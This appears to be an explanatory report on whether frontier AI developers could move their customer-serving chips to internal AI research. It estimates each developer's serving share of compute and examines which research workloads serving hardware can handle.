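# Could AI companies turn their customer-serving compute over to internal AI research?

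## What does it mean to turn a serving fleet over to research?

The companies that build the most capable AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, run large fleets of specialised chips. They use part of each fleet to develop new models and another part to serve customers, including people who chat with an assistant and businesses that send requests to a model from their own software. Turning the serving fleet over to research means using the customer-serving chips inside the company instead, above all to run AI systems that do AI research. The idea comes up in debates about sudden jumps in AI capability because the chips already exist, so a developer could expand its research capacity without waiting for a new data centre.

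### Training, inference and serving

A language model consists mainly of a very large set of numbers, called weights. Training is the computation that sets them. The philosopher Toby Ord, in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), describes three stages: pre-training, where the model learns to predict the next piece of text; post-training, where methods such as reinforcement learning improve it; and deployment, where people use it. Inference means running a trained model on an input to get an output. Serving is inference for customers, whether or not they pay.

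AI companies use a good deal of inference internally, as well as to serve customers. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks many times, software scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights to favour the better ones. Each attempt, known as a rollout, is a piece of inference. Developers also use models to write code, produce training data and grade other models' outputs. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop, describes these uses as routine at massive scale. The relevant distinction is therefore between serving compute, which runs models for customers, and R and D compute, which a company uses for training runs, experiments, data generation and running models for its own staff and systems.

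Experiments test whether research ideas work, and they take more computing capacity than training the finished models does. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI computing, estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that most of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 went to research and experiments rather than final training runs, and it sees the same pattern at other developers.

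Fleets mix chips of different makes and ages, so analysts convert them to a common unit, the H100-equivalent (H100e), named after a widely used Nvidia chip. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) defines a chip's H100e as the number of 8-bit operations it can theoretically perform per second divided by the H100's figure, 1,979 trillion. Nvidia's newer GB200 counts as about 2.5 H100e. OpenAI used roughly 1.7 million H100e at the end of 2025 and split its compute that year about evenly between R&D and inference. Because the unit measures only arithmetic, two fleets with the same H100e count can differ in memory and in the links between chips, which both affect what work a fleet can do.

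### One model, many copies

A developer trains a model once and can then load the same weights onto as many machines as it has, whereas a company can't copy a human researcher it has trained. Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many* gives typical figures of tens of thousands of graphics processors (GPUs) to train a frontier model and a few dozen to run one instance of it. At 40 GPUs per instance, a cluster of 20,000 GPUs could hold 500 instances. Each instance can work on many requests at the same time, so the number of concurrent copies (pieces of work in progress at a given moment) is larger still.

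The reallocation argument applies this property to research:

1. A developer owns or rents a large serving fleet.
2. It trains a model that can do AI research with little or no human help, an automated researcher.
3. It stops serving customers, or serves them much less, and loads the new model onto the chips this frees.
4. A great many automated researchers start work at once, and AI research suddenly speeds up.

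At least one large developer plans for step 2. Toner and colleagues note that OpenAI's stated target for a "true automated AI researcher" is March 2028. On step 4, Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought estimates in Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* that only some tens of top human researchers drive the biggest innovations today, whereas a company with research-capable AI could run thousands or millions of copies beside them.

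### The older argument, with training chips

Earlier versions of the argument were about the chips used to train a model rather than those that serve customers. Holden Karnofsky's 2022 Cold Takes post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* starts from Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which estimates how much computation it would take to train and run an AI system able to transform the economy. Karnofsky assumes 10<sup>30</sup> operations to train the first human-level system and 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second to run it. Dividing one by the other gives 10<sup>16</sup> seconds, or about 300 million years. Whoever trained the system could therefore use the same amount of computation again to run several hundred million copies for a year each.

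That total measures work, so the number of copies that could run at once depends on how long training took. If the training run lasted a year, its chips could run about 300 million copies at a time. If it lasted 100 days, it must have used more chips, which could run over a billion. The number also depends on the compute assumed necessary to run each copy, which Karnofsky set at a tenth of the report's central estimate. Using the central estimate, with training compute held fixed, would reduce 300 million copies to 30 million.

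Carl Shulman makes a case related to Karnofsky's, but starts from the world's chip supply instead of one training cluster. In the interview transcript *Carl Shulman on Dwarkesh Podcast June 2023*, he reasons that doubling the number of computers doubles the number of AI workers that can run. Factories make tens of millions of advanced GPUs a year, so if each did the work of forty or more people, the research workforce would grow from tens of thousands to hundreds of millions. He adds that a better algorithm can be used immediately on every GPU already installed, which would include those in serving fleets, whereas a better chip design helps only the chips made afterwards.

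In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, imagined "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". *The Adolescence of Technology*, which he published in January 2026, repeated the full definition. Under that definition, a developer could use its training chips to run millions of copies of the finished model, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He ties the number of instances to the cluster sizes he expected by about 2027.

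All of these counts assume that each copy uses a modest amount of computation, and Ord showed how strongly they depend on this assumption. If a model must reason at length to reach its best performance, using 100 times the inference per task, the same chips can handle only 1% as many tasks on the day the model is ready.

### What changes when the chips are the serving fleet

Training chips become available when a training run ends, but experiments and the next run also need them. A developer that uses them to run automated researchers takes capacity from the research those researchers are meant to advance. Using the serving fleet avoids this conflict because the next training run does not need it. The fleet also already runs inference, so loading a different model onto it is a smaller change than converting a training cluster. However, customers lose capacity, which reduces the company's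 revenue. And because serving chips do not become available at a set point, as training chips do, the company has to decide to take them away from customers.

The number of chips available to reuse grows with customer demand, whereas in the older argument it grows with the size of the training run. A developer with few customers therefore has little compute to take back. If s is the serving share, the fraction of a developer's compute use that goes to customers, then ending all service multiplies its R and D compute by 1/(1 − s). That factor is 1.25 for a share of one fifth, 2 for one half, and 5 for four fifths.

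Those factors look small beside talk of millions of new researchers, largely because the baselines differ. In an invented example, a developer uses 50% of its compute to serve customers, 45% for training and experiments, and 5% to run automated researchers. If it gave the whole serving fleet to automated researchers, it would have eleven times as many of them, but its R&D compute would only double, and the compute available for their experiments would not grow. Much of the dispute is over whether the elevenfold or the twofold increase better predicts the pace of research.

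### Three uses for the freed capacity

The most familiar use is to run more automated researchers in parallel. Epoch AI models the output of an AI workforce as proportional to I × T<sup>c</sup>, where I is the compute spent running the model, T is the compute spent training it, and c is a constant near 1, with wide uncertainty. In this model, doubling I alone doubles output. That is reasonable for separate customer requests, because twice as many copies can answer twice as many requests. Research doesn't scale as easily, because researchers need experiments to run and can duplicate one another's work. Amodei illustrates the general point with an air force that has run out of planes, where extra pilots don't help much.

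A developer could also run only a few copies and let each one reason for much longer. The copies share the fleet's compute, so giving each one more means running fewer of them. Ord cites work suggesting that ten times more inference on a task often improves results as much as three to ten times more pre-training. The benefit is greatest where a computer can check the answer, as in much of mathematics and programming. He warned in early 2025 that many techniques stop improving at some point, however much compute they receive. Longer reasoning suits a few important problems, such as designing a better training method, more than a research department's daily work.

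The remaining use is to run more experiments or to train models. In Epoch AI's formula this raises T, and with c at 1, doubling both T and I multiplies output by four, although Epoch AI expects such trade-offs to hold only across a few orders of magnitude. Large training runs gain from having their chips in one data centre, as Ord points out, but inference can spread over many sites. Scattered serving chips can therefore do rollouts and generate training data, since both are inference. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero shows how inference can improve a model. Two copies with a search procedure attached played 25,000 games against each other, and the developers then trained the model to predict the search-assisted moves and the final results. Each repetition of this cycle made the model stronger.

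A chip can do only one of these jobs at a time, so anyone estimating what the fleet would achieve needs to state what share of it would do each job.

### Sudden withdrawal, slow diversion and withholding

By giving all new chips to research, a developer can leave its customers' capacity alone and still end up with nearly as much research compute as if it had abruptly cut them off. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025. If a fleet of 100 units, half of it serving customers, quadruples within a year while serving stays at 50 units, R&D compute grows from 50 to 350 units, a factor of seven. Cutting off every customer on the first day would double R&D compute at once, while doing so at the end of the year would add only the last 50 units, an increase of one seventh.

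Slow diversion means turning away a year of growth in demand, but it doesn't disrupt any service that people already rely on, and it gives outsiders less to notice. Sudden withdrawal provides the capacity immediately instead of over the coming months. How much that helps depends on how fast the fleet is already growing and how close the developer's rivals are.

Keeping the best model from customers is also a separate decision from moving chips to research. Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell*, from July 2026, raises the prospect that leading developers will stop selling access to their strongest models and use them to build their own products. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, rejected the idea in an interview that week. A developer that did this could keep serving an older model to the same customers from the same chips, which would free no capacity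 for research. A developer could also turn its serving fleet over to research using a model it had already released. The two may well happen together, since Davidson expects the incentive to keep models private to grow once they drive most research progress, but evidence that a developer has done either one doesn't show that it has done the other.

### The questions on which the argument depends

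Step 1 depends partly on how much of each developer's compute serves customers and whether that share is similar across companies. It also depends on who controls this compute. Developers rent much of it, and Epoch AI cautions that when a cloud company hosts a developer's model for its own clients, the developer may be unable to move those chips to research. Step 3 depends on what the contracts permit, how the lost revenue would affect the company, and whether a government could order the switch in an emergency. It also depends on the hardware, which may suit some kinds of research and not others.

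Step 4 raises the hardest questions: how many automated researchers a given fleet could run and at what speed, whether very long reasoning could solve problems that many ordinary copies could not, and how far extra research labour can replace extra experiments. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns AI self improvement could end in lost human control* sums up the disagreement over the last question. Davidson thinks limited compute might not slow a software-driven acceleration until its late stages, while Epoch AI answers that if labour and compute are complements, the acceleration stalls when compute runs short. Experts convened by Toner and colleagues split along similar lines. Toner and colleagues warn that new data may not settle the matter, because people with different assumptions about how AI research works can interpret the same data differently. Even if research did speed up, a company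 can turn over its fleet only once, so the gain might end there, or the resulting discoveries might keep the pace rising.

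## How much of a developer's compute serves customers?

Serving customers took about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025. In the first half of 2026, it took at most about a third of Anthropic's compute spending, counting both paying and free users. Debates about reallocation often assume that customers use at least as much of a developer's compute as research does, which was roughly true of OpenAI but not of Anthropic. Cutting off every customer would have roughly doubled OpenAI's R&D compute and increased Anthropic's by about half.

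### The fleets at the end of 2025

Developers say little about how many chips they use, so Epoch AI estimates the totals from electrical power, cloud bills and what it knows about particular data centres. The table gives its median estimates for December 2025, each with a range that it thinks has a 90% chance of containing the true figure. SpaceXAI, which SpaceX now owns, was formerly called xAI.

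| Developer | Median (million H100e) | 90% interval | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | Its own statement of its power capacity |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | Google's chip holdings and DeepMind's estimated share |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | OpenAI's estimate of Anthropic's power capacity |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Meta's chip holdings and the lab's estimated share |
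| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | Company statements about its Colossus data centres |

The OpenAI estimate has the firmest basis. OpenAI disclosed that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025, up from 0.2 gigawatts two years earlier. To convert power into chips, Epoch AI assumes that the chips added each year matched the mix of chip models Nvidia was selling six weeks to six months earlier, which allows time for installation. It then divides the power by what each chip draws, including its share of the server and other equipment, and gets a little under 900 H100e per megawatt. As a check, Epoch AI also estimated the total from OpenAI's reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion for 2025 and the rental price of chips, which gave a similar figure of 1.64 million H100e. The two methods agree less well for the end of 2024, at 384,000 and 506,000.

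Anthropic's power figure of 1.4 gigawatts comes from a memo to investors by OpenAI, a competitor with an interest in the comparison. Epoch AI assumes that about half of that power ran Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which do less arithmetic per watt than the Nvidia and Google chips in the rest of the fleet. One Amazon campus in Indiana, built for Anthropic, held about 470,000 H100e, so a total of around a million for Anthropic is plausible. Anthropic's reported cloud bill for 2025 fits the memo less well, since it was only 42% of OpenAI's, while Anthropic's power in the memo was about three quarters of OpenAI's. Epoch AI suggests that much of Anthropic's capacity may have arrived late in the year, or that its chips were cheaper.

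DeepMind and Meta's AI lab share chips with the rest of their parent companies, which makes estimates for them more uncertain. Google had roughly 3.4 million H100e operational, and Epoch AI thinks DeepMind used between a third and two thirds of them. The rest ran Google's other products or served outside cloud customers. Meta also divides its chips between its AI lab and its advertising and recommendation systems.

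Figures for all these fleets go out of date quickly. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times its 2025 budget. In May 2026, SpaceX agreed to rent Anthropic all of its Colossus 1 data centre, which has about 280,000 H100e that SpaceXAI had previously used itself.

### OpenAI's serving share rose

OpenAI's cloud bill for 2024 was $6.8 billion. It spent about $5 billion that year on R&D compute, according to *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026). That leaves roughly $2 billion for inference, or between a quarter and 30% of the total. In 2025 the bill reached $16.3 billion, of which Epoch AI attributes about $8 billion to R&D. If OpenAI had split its fleet evenly at the end of that year, R&D and inference would each have had close to 900,000 H100e.

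OpenAI's spending on compute for serving customers more than quadrupled in a year, while its spending on R&D compute rose by about 60%. A likely reason serving grew faster is that OpenAI has so many users, around a billion by Epoch AI's estimate.

The share nearly doubled in one year, so it may well have changed again since. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* notes that OpenAI has postponed its stock market listing until 2027. OpenAI's filing remains confidential, so its split for 2025 comes from reported figures that can't be checked against a published prospectus.

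### Anthropic's serving share fell

Anthropic published its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 26 October 2026. A company must file an S-1 with the US securities regulator before it sells shares to the public. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* uses the prospectus's accounts to estimate how the company divided its compute spending.

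| Anthropic's compute spending | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
| Serving paying customers, at most | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion |
| Free access, at most | $0.12 billion | $0.64 billion |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion |
| Paid serving as a share of the total, at most | 44% | 27% |

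The figures for paid serving are upper limits because they count all of Anthropic's "cost of revenue" as compute, though it may include other expenses. Free access adds at most 5 percentage points in the first period and 7 in the second, raising the maximum share for all serving to 49% and 34%. In early 2025, Anthropic could therefore have come close to the even split that the premise assumes.

The share of Anthropic's compute spending that went to serving customers fell because spending on training, research and internal use rose about fivefold between the two periods, while spending on paying customers slightly more than doubled. Revenue rose fourteenfold, so the serving share is a poor measure of customer demand. Anthropic could have devoted more compute to customers, since its filing reports that demand regularly exceeded the compute it had. The company describes its compute as "a single,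 shared resource across all workloads" and does not disclose how it allocates it. Anthropic therefore has no separate serving fleet, and its managers already choose between customers and research whenever they divide the pool.

An estimate that predates the filing supports the same conclusion. Using press reports of Anthropic's finances, Epoch AI calculated that the company spent $4.1 billion on R&D compute and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025, so serving customers took 40% of the total. Epoch inferred the inference figure from a reported gross margin, so the exact share is somewhat uncertain. The Wall Street Journal later reported a higher total of $7.3 billion from the draft prospectus, in a passage quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. With that total, $2.7 billion of inference would be 37%.

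The fall may have partly reversed in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic added its results for those months in *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 2 November. Compute and infrastructure cost $9.863 billion, according to Sacra, more than in the whole first half. The company blamed its operating loss mainly on $5 billion of capacity obtained through short-term commitments. The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* describes this capacity as far more expensive than capacity under multi-year agreements.

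Anthropic buys short-term capacity when demand exceeds what it has already ordered. If all $5 billion fell in the quarter and went to serving customers, it would account for half of the quarter's spending, before counting any of the cheaper chips that also served them. It would be a smaller share of the fleet, because short-term capacity costs more per chip-hour. If it cost twice as much, the $5 billion would have bought only about a third of the chip-hours. Because Anthropic pools its compute, the purchase doesn't show which work the chips did, but it is a good reason not to treat 27% as settled.

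### The other developers

Google's accounts allow only a loose estimate for DeepMind. Alphabet, Google's parent, reported nearly $17 billion in 2025 for a category of central spending that is mostly AI research. Epoch AI infers from this that DeepMind used on the order of a million H100e for R&D. Subtracting that from the median estimate of the fleet leaves about 37% for serving. But the interval for the fleet runs from 1 million to 2.5 million H100e, so the same subtraction could give anywhere from almost nothing to about 60%.

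SpaceX's prospectus suggests that SpaceXAI uses a small share of its compute to serve customers. In 2025, the infrastructure and cloud costs it books as R&D rose by $1.44 billion, while those it books as the cost of providing services rose by $412 million. Services therefore accounted for just over a fifth of the combined increase, and some of that went to running the social network X. These figures are year-on-year changes, so they do not show how the whole fleet is divided. Epoch AI estimates how many chips Meta's lab gets, but not how the lab divides them between research and serving customers.

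Two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, published detailed financial accounts when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. According to Epoch AI's figures, inference made up 21% of MiniMax's compute spending in the first nine months of 2025 and about 5% of Z.ai's in the first half of that year, so neither company had much customer-serving compute to move to research.

### Comparisons that mislead

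Comparing serving only with final training runs, the ones that produce a named model, can make serving look far larger than research, because those runs are a small part of R&D compute spending. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of final runs from the number of operations each model needed, the speed of the chips, the fraction of that speed that training usually achieves, and the hourly rental price. They compared it with R&D compute spending over a period shifted one quarter earlier than the releases, since developers pay for the work some months before a release. Final runs took about 10% of that spending at OpenAI, 12% at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax. In 2024, OpenAI spent nearly four times as much on serving as on final training runs, but well under half as much as on R&D altogether.

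Figures for the whole industry can mislead in the same direction. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five developers in the table above used less than half of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. Others use the rest for work such as recommending videos, running open-weight models and serving smaller companies' products. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the five use 45% of the world's AI compute and devote 40% of their share to serving customers, while everyone else devotes 80% of theirs to inference. Inference would then take 62% of the world's AI compute, even though the five together devote only 40% of theirs to it.

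A developer's own total for inference overstates the compute that serves customers, because it includes work for the developer's own staff. Anthropic books the cost of using Claude internally as R&D, so its serving share correctly leaves this out. A figure for all inference would count some automated research as capacity that could still be taken from customers. The error could soon become large. Epoch AI's October 2026 entry in *Data Insights* reports that OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents, which write and run software with limited supervision, was doubling roughly every month. If that continued, OpenAI could build up a sizeable automated workforce out of its R&D budget before it took any chips from customers.

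Spending shares also differ from shares of computation, because older contracts, custom chips and short-term rentals have different prices per chip-hour. Denain and Wu add that experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final training runs, because researchers wait between runs, fix faults and restart failed jobs. The shares also depend on which machines are counted. Epoch AI's total for OpenAI probably leaves out the machines Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models, while its total for Anthropic includes the equivalent capacity at cloud partners.

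### How far research compute could grow

When a developer stops serving all customers, R&D's share of its compute rises from 1 − s to 1, which multiplies R&D compute by 1/(1 − s). The table applies this multiplier to the serving shares above.

| Developer and period | Serving share (s) | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | 0.26–0.29 | about 1.4 |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about 0.5 | about 2.0 |
| Anthropic, first half of 2025 | at most 0.44–0.49 | at most 1.8–2.0 |
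| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | at most 0.27–0.34 | at most 1.4–1.5 |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | 0.21 | 1.3 |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | 0.05 | 1.05 |

For Anthropic, the lower figure in each range covers only paying customers, and the higher one adds free users. The calculation uses spending as a proxy for chips. It assumes that every chip used for serving can also be used for research and that the company can keep paying for those chips.

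No developer in the table has a multiplier above 2. The multiplier is more sensitive to changes in the share when the share is higher, so uncertainty about the share matters more for OpenAI than for Anthropic. If OpenAI's true share were 60% instead of 50%, its multiplier would be 2.5 instead of 2, whereas the 7 percentage points of free access at Anthropic change its multiplier by only about 0.15.

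Ordinary growth would produce the same increases within months. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that compute spending is growing about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. If the split between research and serving stayed the same, Anthropic's R&D spending would rise by half in about three and a half months, and OpenAI's would double in seven or eight. However, a company that cut off its customers and kept expanding would grow from a higher base.

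DeepMind and Meta's lab could also get compute that the formula doesn't count, because their parent companies own many chips that neither lab uses. By Epoch AI's median estimates, giving DeepMind all of Google's working AI chips would slightly more than double the lab's total compute, before it diverted any from users of its own models. Google would have to take the extra chips from search, advertising and paying cloud customers.

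### Chips that stand idle off-peak

A developer might be able to free some compute for research without turning customers away. Demand for AI services varies over the day, so a fleet large enough for the busiest hours has spare chips in the quieter ones. Kim (2026), in *the great compute crunch*, describes heavy users who rearrange their working days around peak hours and usage-limit resets, which suggests that demand varies a lot over the day.

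The share of a developer's compute that serves customers is hard to establish. Epoch AI counts the chips available to each developer but does not model how busy they are. In a revenue calculation from September 2026, 22V Research (2026) assumed that Anthropic used 60% of its capacity and sold half to customers. Anthropic's filing soon showed that serving paying customers had accounted for much less than half of its compute spending in the first half of the year.

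Even so, the 60% figure can be used to estimate what idle chips could contribute. If serving chips were busy 60% of the time, 40% of their capacity would be available on average. At a serving share of 0.3, that would be 12% of the whole fleet and would raise R&D compute by about 17%. At a share of 0.5, it would be 20% of the fleet and would raise R&D compute by 40%. The multiplier already includes both gains, because a developer's serving costs cover idle hours as well as busy ones.

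The true gain is probably smaller. Developers need some spare chips for sudden surges and breakdowns, and a company that pools its compute, as Anthropic does, may already use spare chips for research when customer demand is low. Shortages also even out demand over the day, because customers who move work to the night to avoid limits use capacity that would otherwise have been free. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) judged in April that the industry was not buying enough compute to meet full demand.

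## Can the chips that serve customers do research work?

Most chips that serve customers can also do research work. At the end of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic relied almost entirely on chips that can train models as well as run them, and running an automated researcher takes much the same computation as answering a customer. Serving clusters are less suited to large training runs, which need fast links between thousands of chips, because they may lack those links. A developer could probably have automated researchers running on former serving chips within hours, but turning the same chips into a large training cluster could take weeks or months if it meant installing new network equipment.

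### What serving requires

A model answers a request in two stages. In prefill, it processes the whole input at once. In decode, it writes the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, with another pass through the model for each token. The speed of a chip's arithmetic usually limits prefill, while the speed of its memory limits decode, as Ma and Patterson explain in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (2026).

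The survey *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) uses the roofline model to quantify the difference. A chip can perform at most min(P, B × I) operations per second, where P is its peak arithmetic speed, B is the number of bytes it can read from memory per second, and I is the number of operations it performs per byte read. An H100 can perform 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations and read about 3.35 trillion bytes per second, so it can reach full speed only if it performs at least about 590 operations per byte.

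An 8-bit weight occupies one byte, and using it on one token takes two operations, a multiplication and an addition. With a 10,000-token input, prefill does 20,000 operations for each byte of weights, far above the threshold. Decoding a single request does only two, so the chip could use only about 0.3% of its arithmetic capacity. Operators therefore decode many requests in a batch, so the chip fetches each weight once for all of them. Reaching full speed would take a batch of almost 300 requests, and more in a mixture-of-experts model, where each token uses only some of the weights.

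Batching doesn't help with reading the key-value (KV) cache, where the model stores intermediate results for every token already in a conversation so that it doesn't have to compute them again. Each request has its own cache, and the chip must read it again for each new token, so memory speed limits that part of decode whatever the batch size.

The cache also takes up memory. A model with 80 layers that stores 2,048 one-byte numbers per layer for each token would need about 164 kilobytes per token, or 16 gigabytes for a conversation of 100,000 tokens. A server with 240 gigabytes left after loading the weights could hold only 14 such conversations at once, even if its chips could process more.

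Decode therefore leaves much of a general-purpose chip unused. *SPAD* (2025) found in simulation that an H100 with half its cores would take only 22% longer to decode. Counts of H100-equivalents (H100e) measure only arithmetic, so they can misstate decode capacity. By Epoch AI's figures, Amazon's Trainium2 does 8-bit arithmetic at 66% of an H100's speed but reads memory at 87% of its speed, or about 2.9 trillion bytes a second. Anthropic's many Trainium2 chips should therefore be better at decode than you would expect from their H100e count.

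### What a large training run needs as well

Training resembles prefill in that both process many tokens in parallel, but training needs much more memory per weight. Serving chips store each weight in one or two bytes. A common training setup uses about 16 bytes per weight, because the chips also store a gradient (the direction in which the weight should change), running averages of past gradients, and a more precise copy of the weight. A model with 8 billion weights needs 8 gigabytes to serve at 8 bits per weight and about 128 gigabytes to train, before counting temporary results. A model with a trillion weights needs about 16 terabytes to train, which would fill the memory of 200 H100s.

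Communication between chips is usually the greater obstacle. In the standard training method, groups of chips process different batches of text, then combine their gradients before any group begins the next step, so one slow link can delay the whole run. *ROSE* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives speeds of 10 to 200 gigabits per second for links between research and serving clusters in separate data centres. A trillion-weight model produces about two terabytes of gradients at each step, which would take 80 seconds to cross a single 200-gigabit link. If the arithmetic for each step took ten seconds, the chips would be idle for most of the run.

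Data centres can use many links in parallel, so distance doesn't rule out training one model across several of them. Nvidia sells a network for connecting sites and claims it makes data exchange between them 1.9 times faster. Even so, developers prefer to keep a large training run at one site.

Serving also needs good links between chips, because a large model doesn't fit on one chip. But each copy of the model occupies at most a few dozen chips, and different copies don't need to communicate. A network built only for serving can therefore connect the chips within each copy very well and the copies to one another poorly. Ma and Patterson add that decode sends small, frequent messages, so low latency matters more than high bandwidth.

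Whether a developer could use its customer-serving chips for a very large training run depends on where the chips are and how they are networked. Amazon's Indiana campus for Anthropic, for example, has enough chips for such a run. A developer that serves customers from a campus like that, on a network suitable for training, could use the same chips for both serving and training, while one that rents small clusters in many places could not.

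### Which chips can train

OpenAI uses mostly Nvidia GPUs. Epoch AI's model of the fleet implies that at the end of 2025 it had about three chips of the H100's generation for every two of the newer Blackwell generation. Chips of either generation can both train models and serve them to customers. Anthropic uses a mix of Nvidia GPUs, Amazon's Trainium2 chips and Google's TPU chips. Amazon sells Trainium2 for both training and serving. Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* describes Ironwood, the newest generally available TPU, as suitable for large-scale training and inference, in groups of 9,216 linked chips.

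By these estimates, almost none of the two companies' capacity could be used only for inference. Epoch AI bases its estimate of OpenAI's chips on Nvidia's overall sales, so it could have missed a small number of specialised chips, but not enough to change the result much.

In January 2026, Ma and Patterson noted that nobody had yet designed a GPU or TPU solely for language-model inference. Google has since split its TPU line into the TPU 8t for training and the TPU 8i for inference, which Vahdat presents in *Our eighth generation TPUs*. The 8t comes in groups of 9,600 chips, while the 8i layout he describes has groups of 1,152. Vahdat states that both chips can run various workloads, and Google Cloud recommends the 8i for post-training as well as inference. A fleet of 8i chips could therefore do a good deal of research, though it would suit the largest training runs less well. In mid-November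 2026, Google still listed both chips as "coming soon".

Nvidia's Groq 3 LPX is much more specialised. It speeds up decode by keeping data in SRAM, a very fast memory built into the chip. According to daily.dev, each chip can read this memory at 150 trillion bytes per second, about 45 times the H100's rate. But each chip has only 500 megabytes of SRAM, so a rack of 256 holds 128 gigabytes. Training the 8-billion-weight model from the earlier example would fill the rack. Slower external memory can hold more, but using it gives up the speed that is the chip's main advantage. Nvidia offers the LPX purely for inference, alongside ordinary GPUs that do the prefill.

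A chip like this could, however, be very useful for automated researchers. In one benchmark Nvidia cites, the LPX produced 3,400 tokens per second running a model with 31 billion weights on 100,000-token contexts. Nvidia announced full production only in August 2026 and named Nebius as the first AI cloud company to adopt it, so it can't yet be a large part of any developer's fleet.

Cerebras also builds wafer-sized chips around SRAM. Ma and Patterson write that both Cerebras and Groq had to add external memory after language models grew too large for their chips. Cerebras has sold its systems for training as well as inference, so chips built around SRAM aren't necessarily limited to inference. According to daily.dev, Amazon now pairs Cerebras's chip with its own Trainium 3 to serve models.

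Nvidia designed another chip, the Rubin CPX, for prefill. Because prefill depends less on memory speed, the original version used ordinary graphics memory instead of the faster kind in most AI chips, according to *Rubin CPX*. Tom's Hardware reported in *Nvidia removes Rubin CPX accelerators from its roadmap* (2026) that Nvidia had dropped the chip from its plans by March 2026. But 李, in *郭明錤：英伟达重启推理预填充优化芯片Rubin CPX项目*, relays the analyst Ming-Chi Kuo's claim that Nvidia has redesigned it with faster memory and will begin production in early 2027. By this account, the new version would do nearly as much arithmetic as a standard Rubin GPU, with less than half the bandwidth to neighbouring chips. It might work for small training jobs, but large ones would run badly.

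Developers may also add their own inference chips. In *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, Dean (2025) expected the leading company to run most of its automated researchers on specialised inference chips by late 2027. If serving fleets shift toward such chips, taking them from customers would mainly let a company run more automated researchers. It would add little capacity for the training experiments those researchers want to run.

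### How well each kind of research fits

An automated researcher reads code and results, writes text, runs a command, then reads the output. A customer's coding agent goes through the same cycle of prefill and decode, so a serving cluster suits this work very well. The researcher also needs ordinary processors (CPUs) to run the code it writes, and a serving cluster may have too few of them.

Rollouts also require every machine generating attempts to receive the new weights after each training step. Between updates, the machines can work independently. Generating synthetic data is even easier because the weights stay fixed and no customer is waiting for a reply, so the developer can use larger batches than a chat service could. Evaluations, which test what a model can do, are also mostly inference, with CPUs for tasks that involve running code. They suit customer-serving chips well but would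 probably occupy only a small part of a large fleet.

Small training experiments can run on a single server. A server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes of memory and fast links between its chips, which is enough to train the 8-billion-weight model. A large serving fleet could run thousands of experiments of this size at once. But results from small models don't always hold for large ones, so researchers also need experiments on hundreds or thousands of chips. Whether a site can run those depends on its network. Pre-training a frontier model is the hardest case, since it can occupy tens of thousands of chips for months.

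The table sums up the likely fit. "Decode chips" means chips like the Groq 3 LPX, working beside ordinary GPUs.

| Research work | Main needs | Serving cluster of GPUs or TPUs | Decode chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated researchers | Inference with long contexts, CPUs | Very good, with enough CPUs | Very good |
| Rollouts | Inference, frequent weight updates | Good | Possible |
| Synthetic data | Cheap inference in large batches | Very good | Possible, but their speed adds little |
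| Evaluations | Inference, CPUs for some tasks | Very good | Good |
| Small experiments | Training on one or a few servers | Good | Unsuitable |
| Large experiments | Fast links between hundreds or thousands of chips | Depends on the site | Unsuitable |
| Pre-training | Fast links between tens of thousands of chips | Usually poor | Unsuitable |

Serving chips that are poorly suited to training can still help with it, because a developer can move inference from its research clusters to those chips and use the freed research chips for training. Gao and colleagues found that rollouts, a form of inference, took over 70% of the time in their reinforcement-learning jobs. If a training cluster had been doing both the rollouts and the weight updates, moving all the rollouts to former serving chips would leave it with less than 30% of the work. It could then make more than three times as many updates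 in the same time, as long as the serving chips produced rollouts fast enough. This works only until the research clusters have no inference left to move, and it doesn't speed up pre-training runs that already use every chip for training.

### Tests of rollouts on borrowed chips

Several research teams have run rollouts on spare or unreliable chips. *RLBoost* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) kept a fixed cluster for training and sent some of the rollouts to preemptible GPUs, which a cloud company rents out cheaply and can take back at any time. The system saved each rollout token by token, so when a GPU was taken back, another could continue from the last saved token after a single prefill. On models with 8 to 32 billion weights, training throughput was 1.51 to 1.97 times that of the fixed cluster alone, and training per dollar rose by 28% to 49%.

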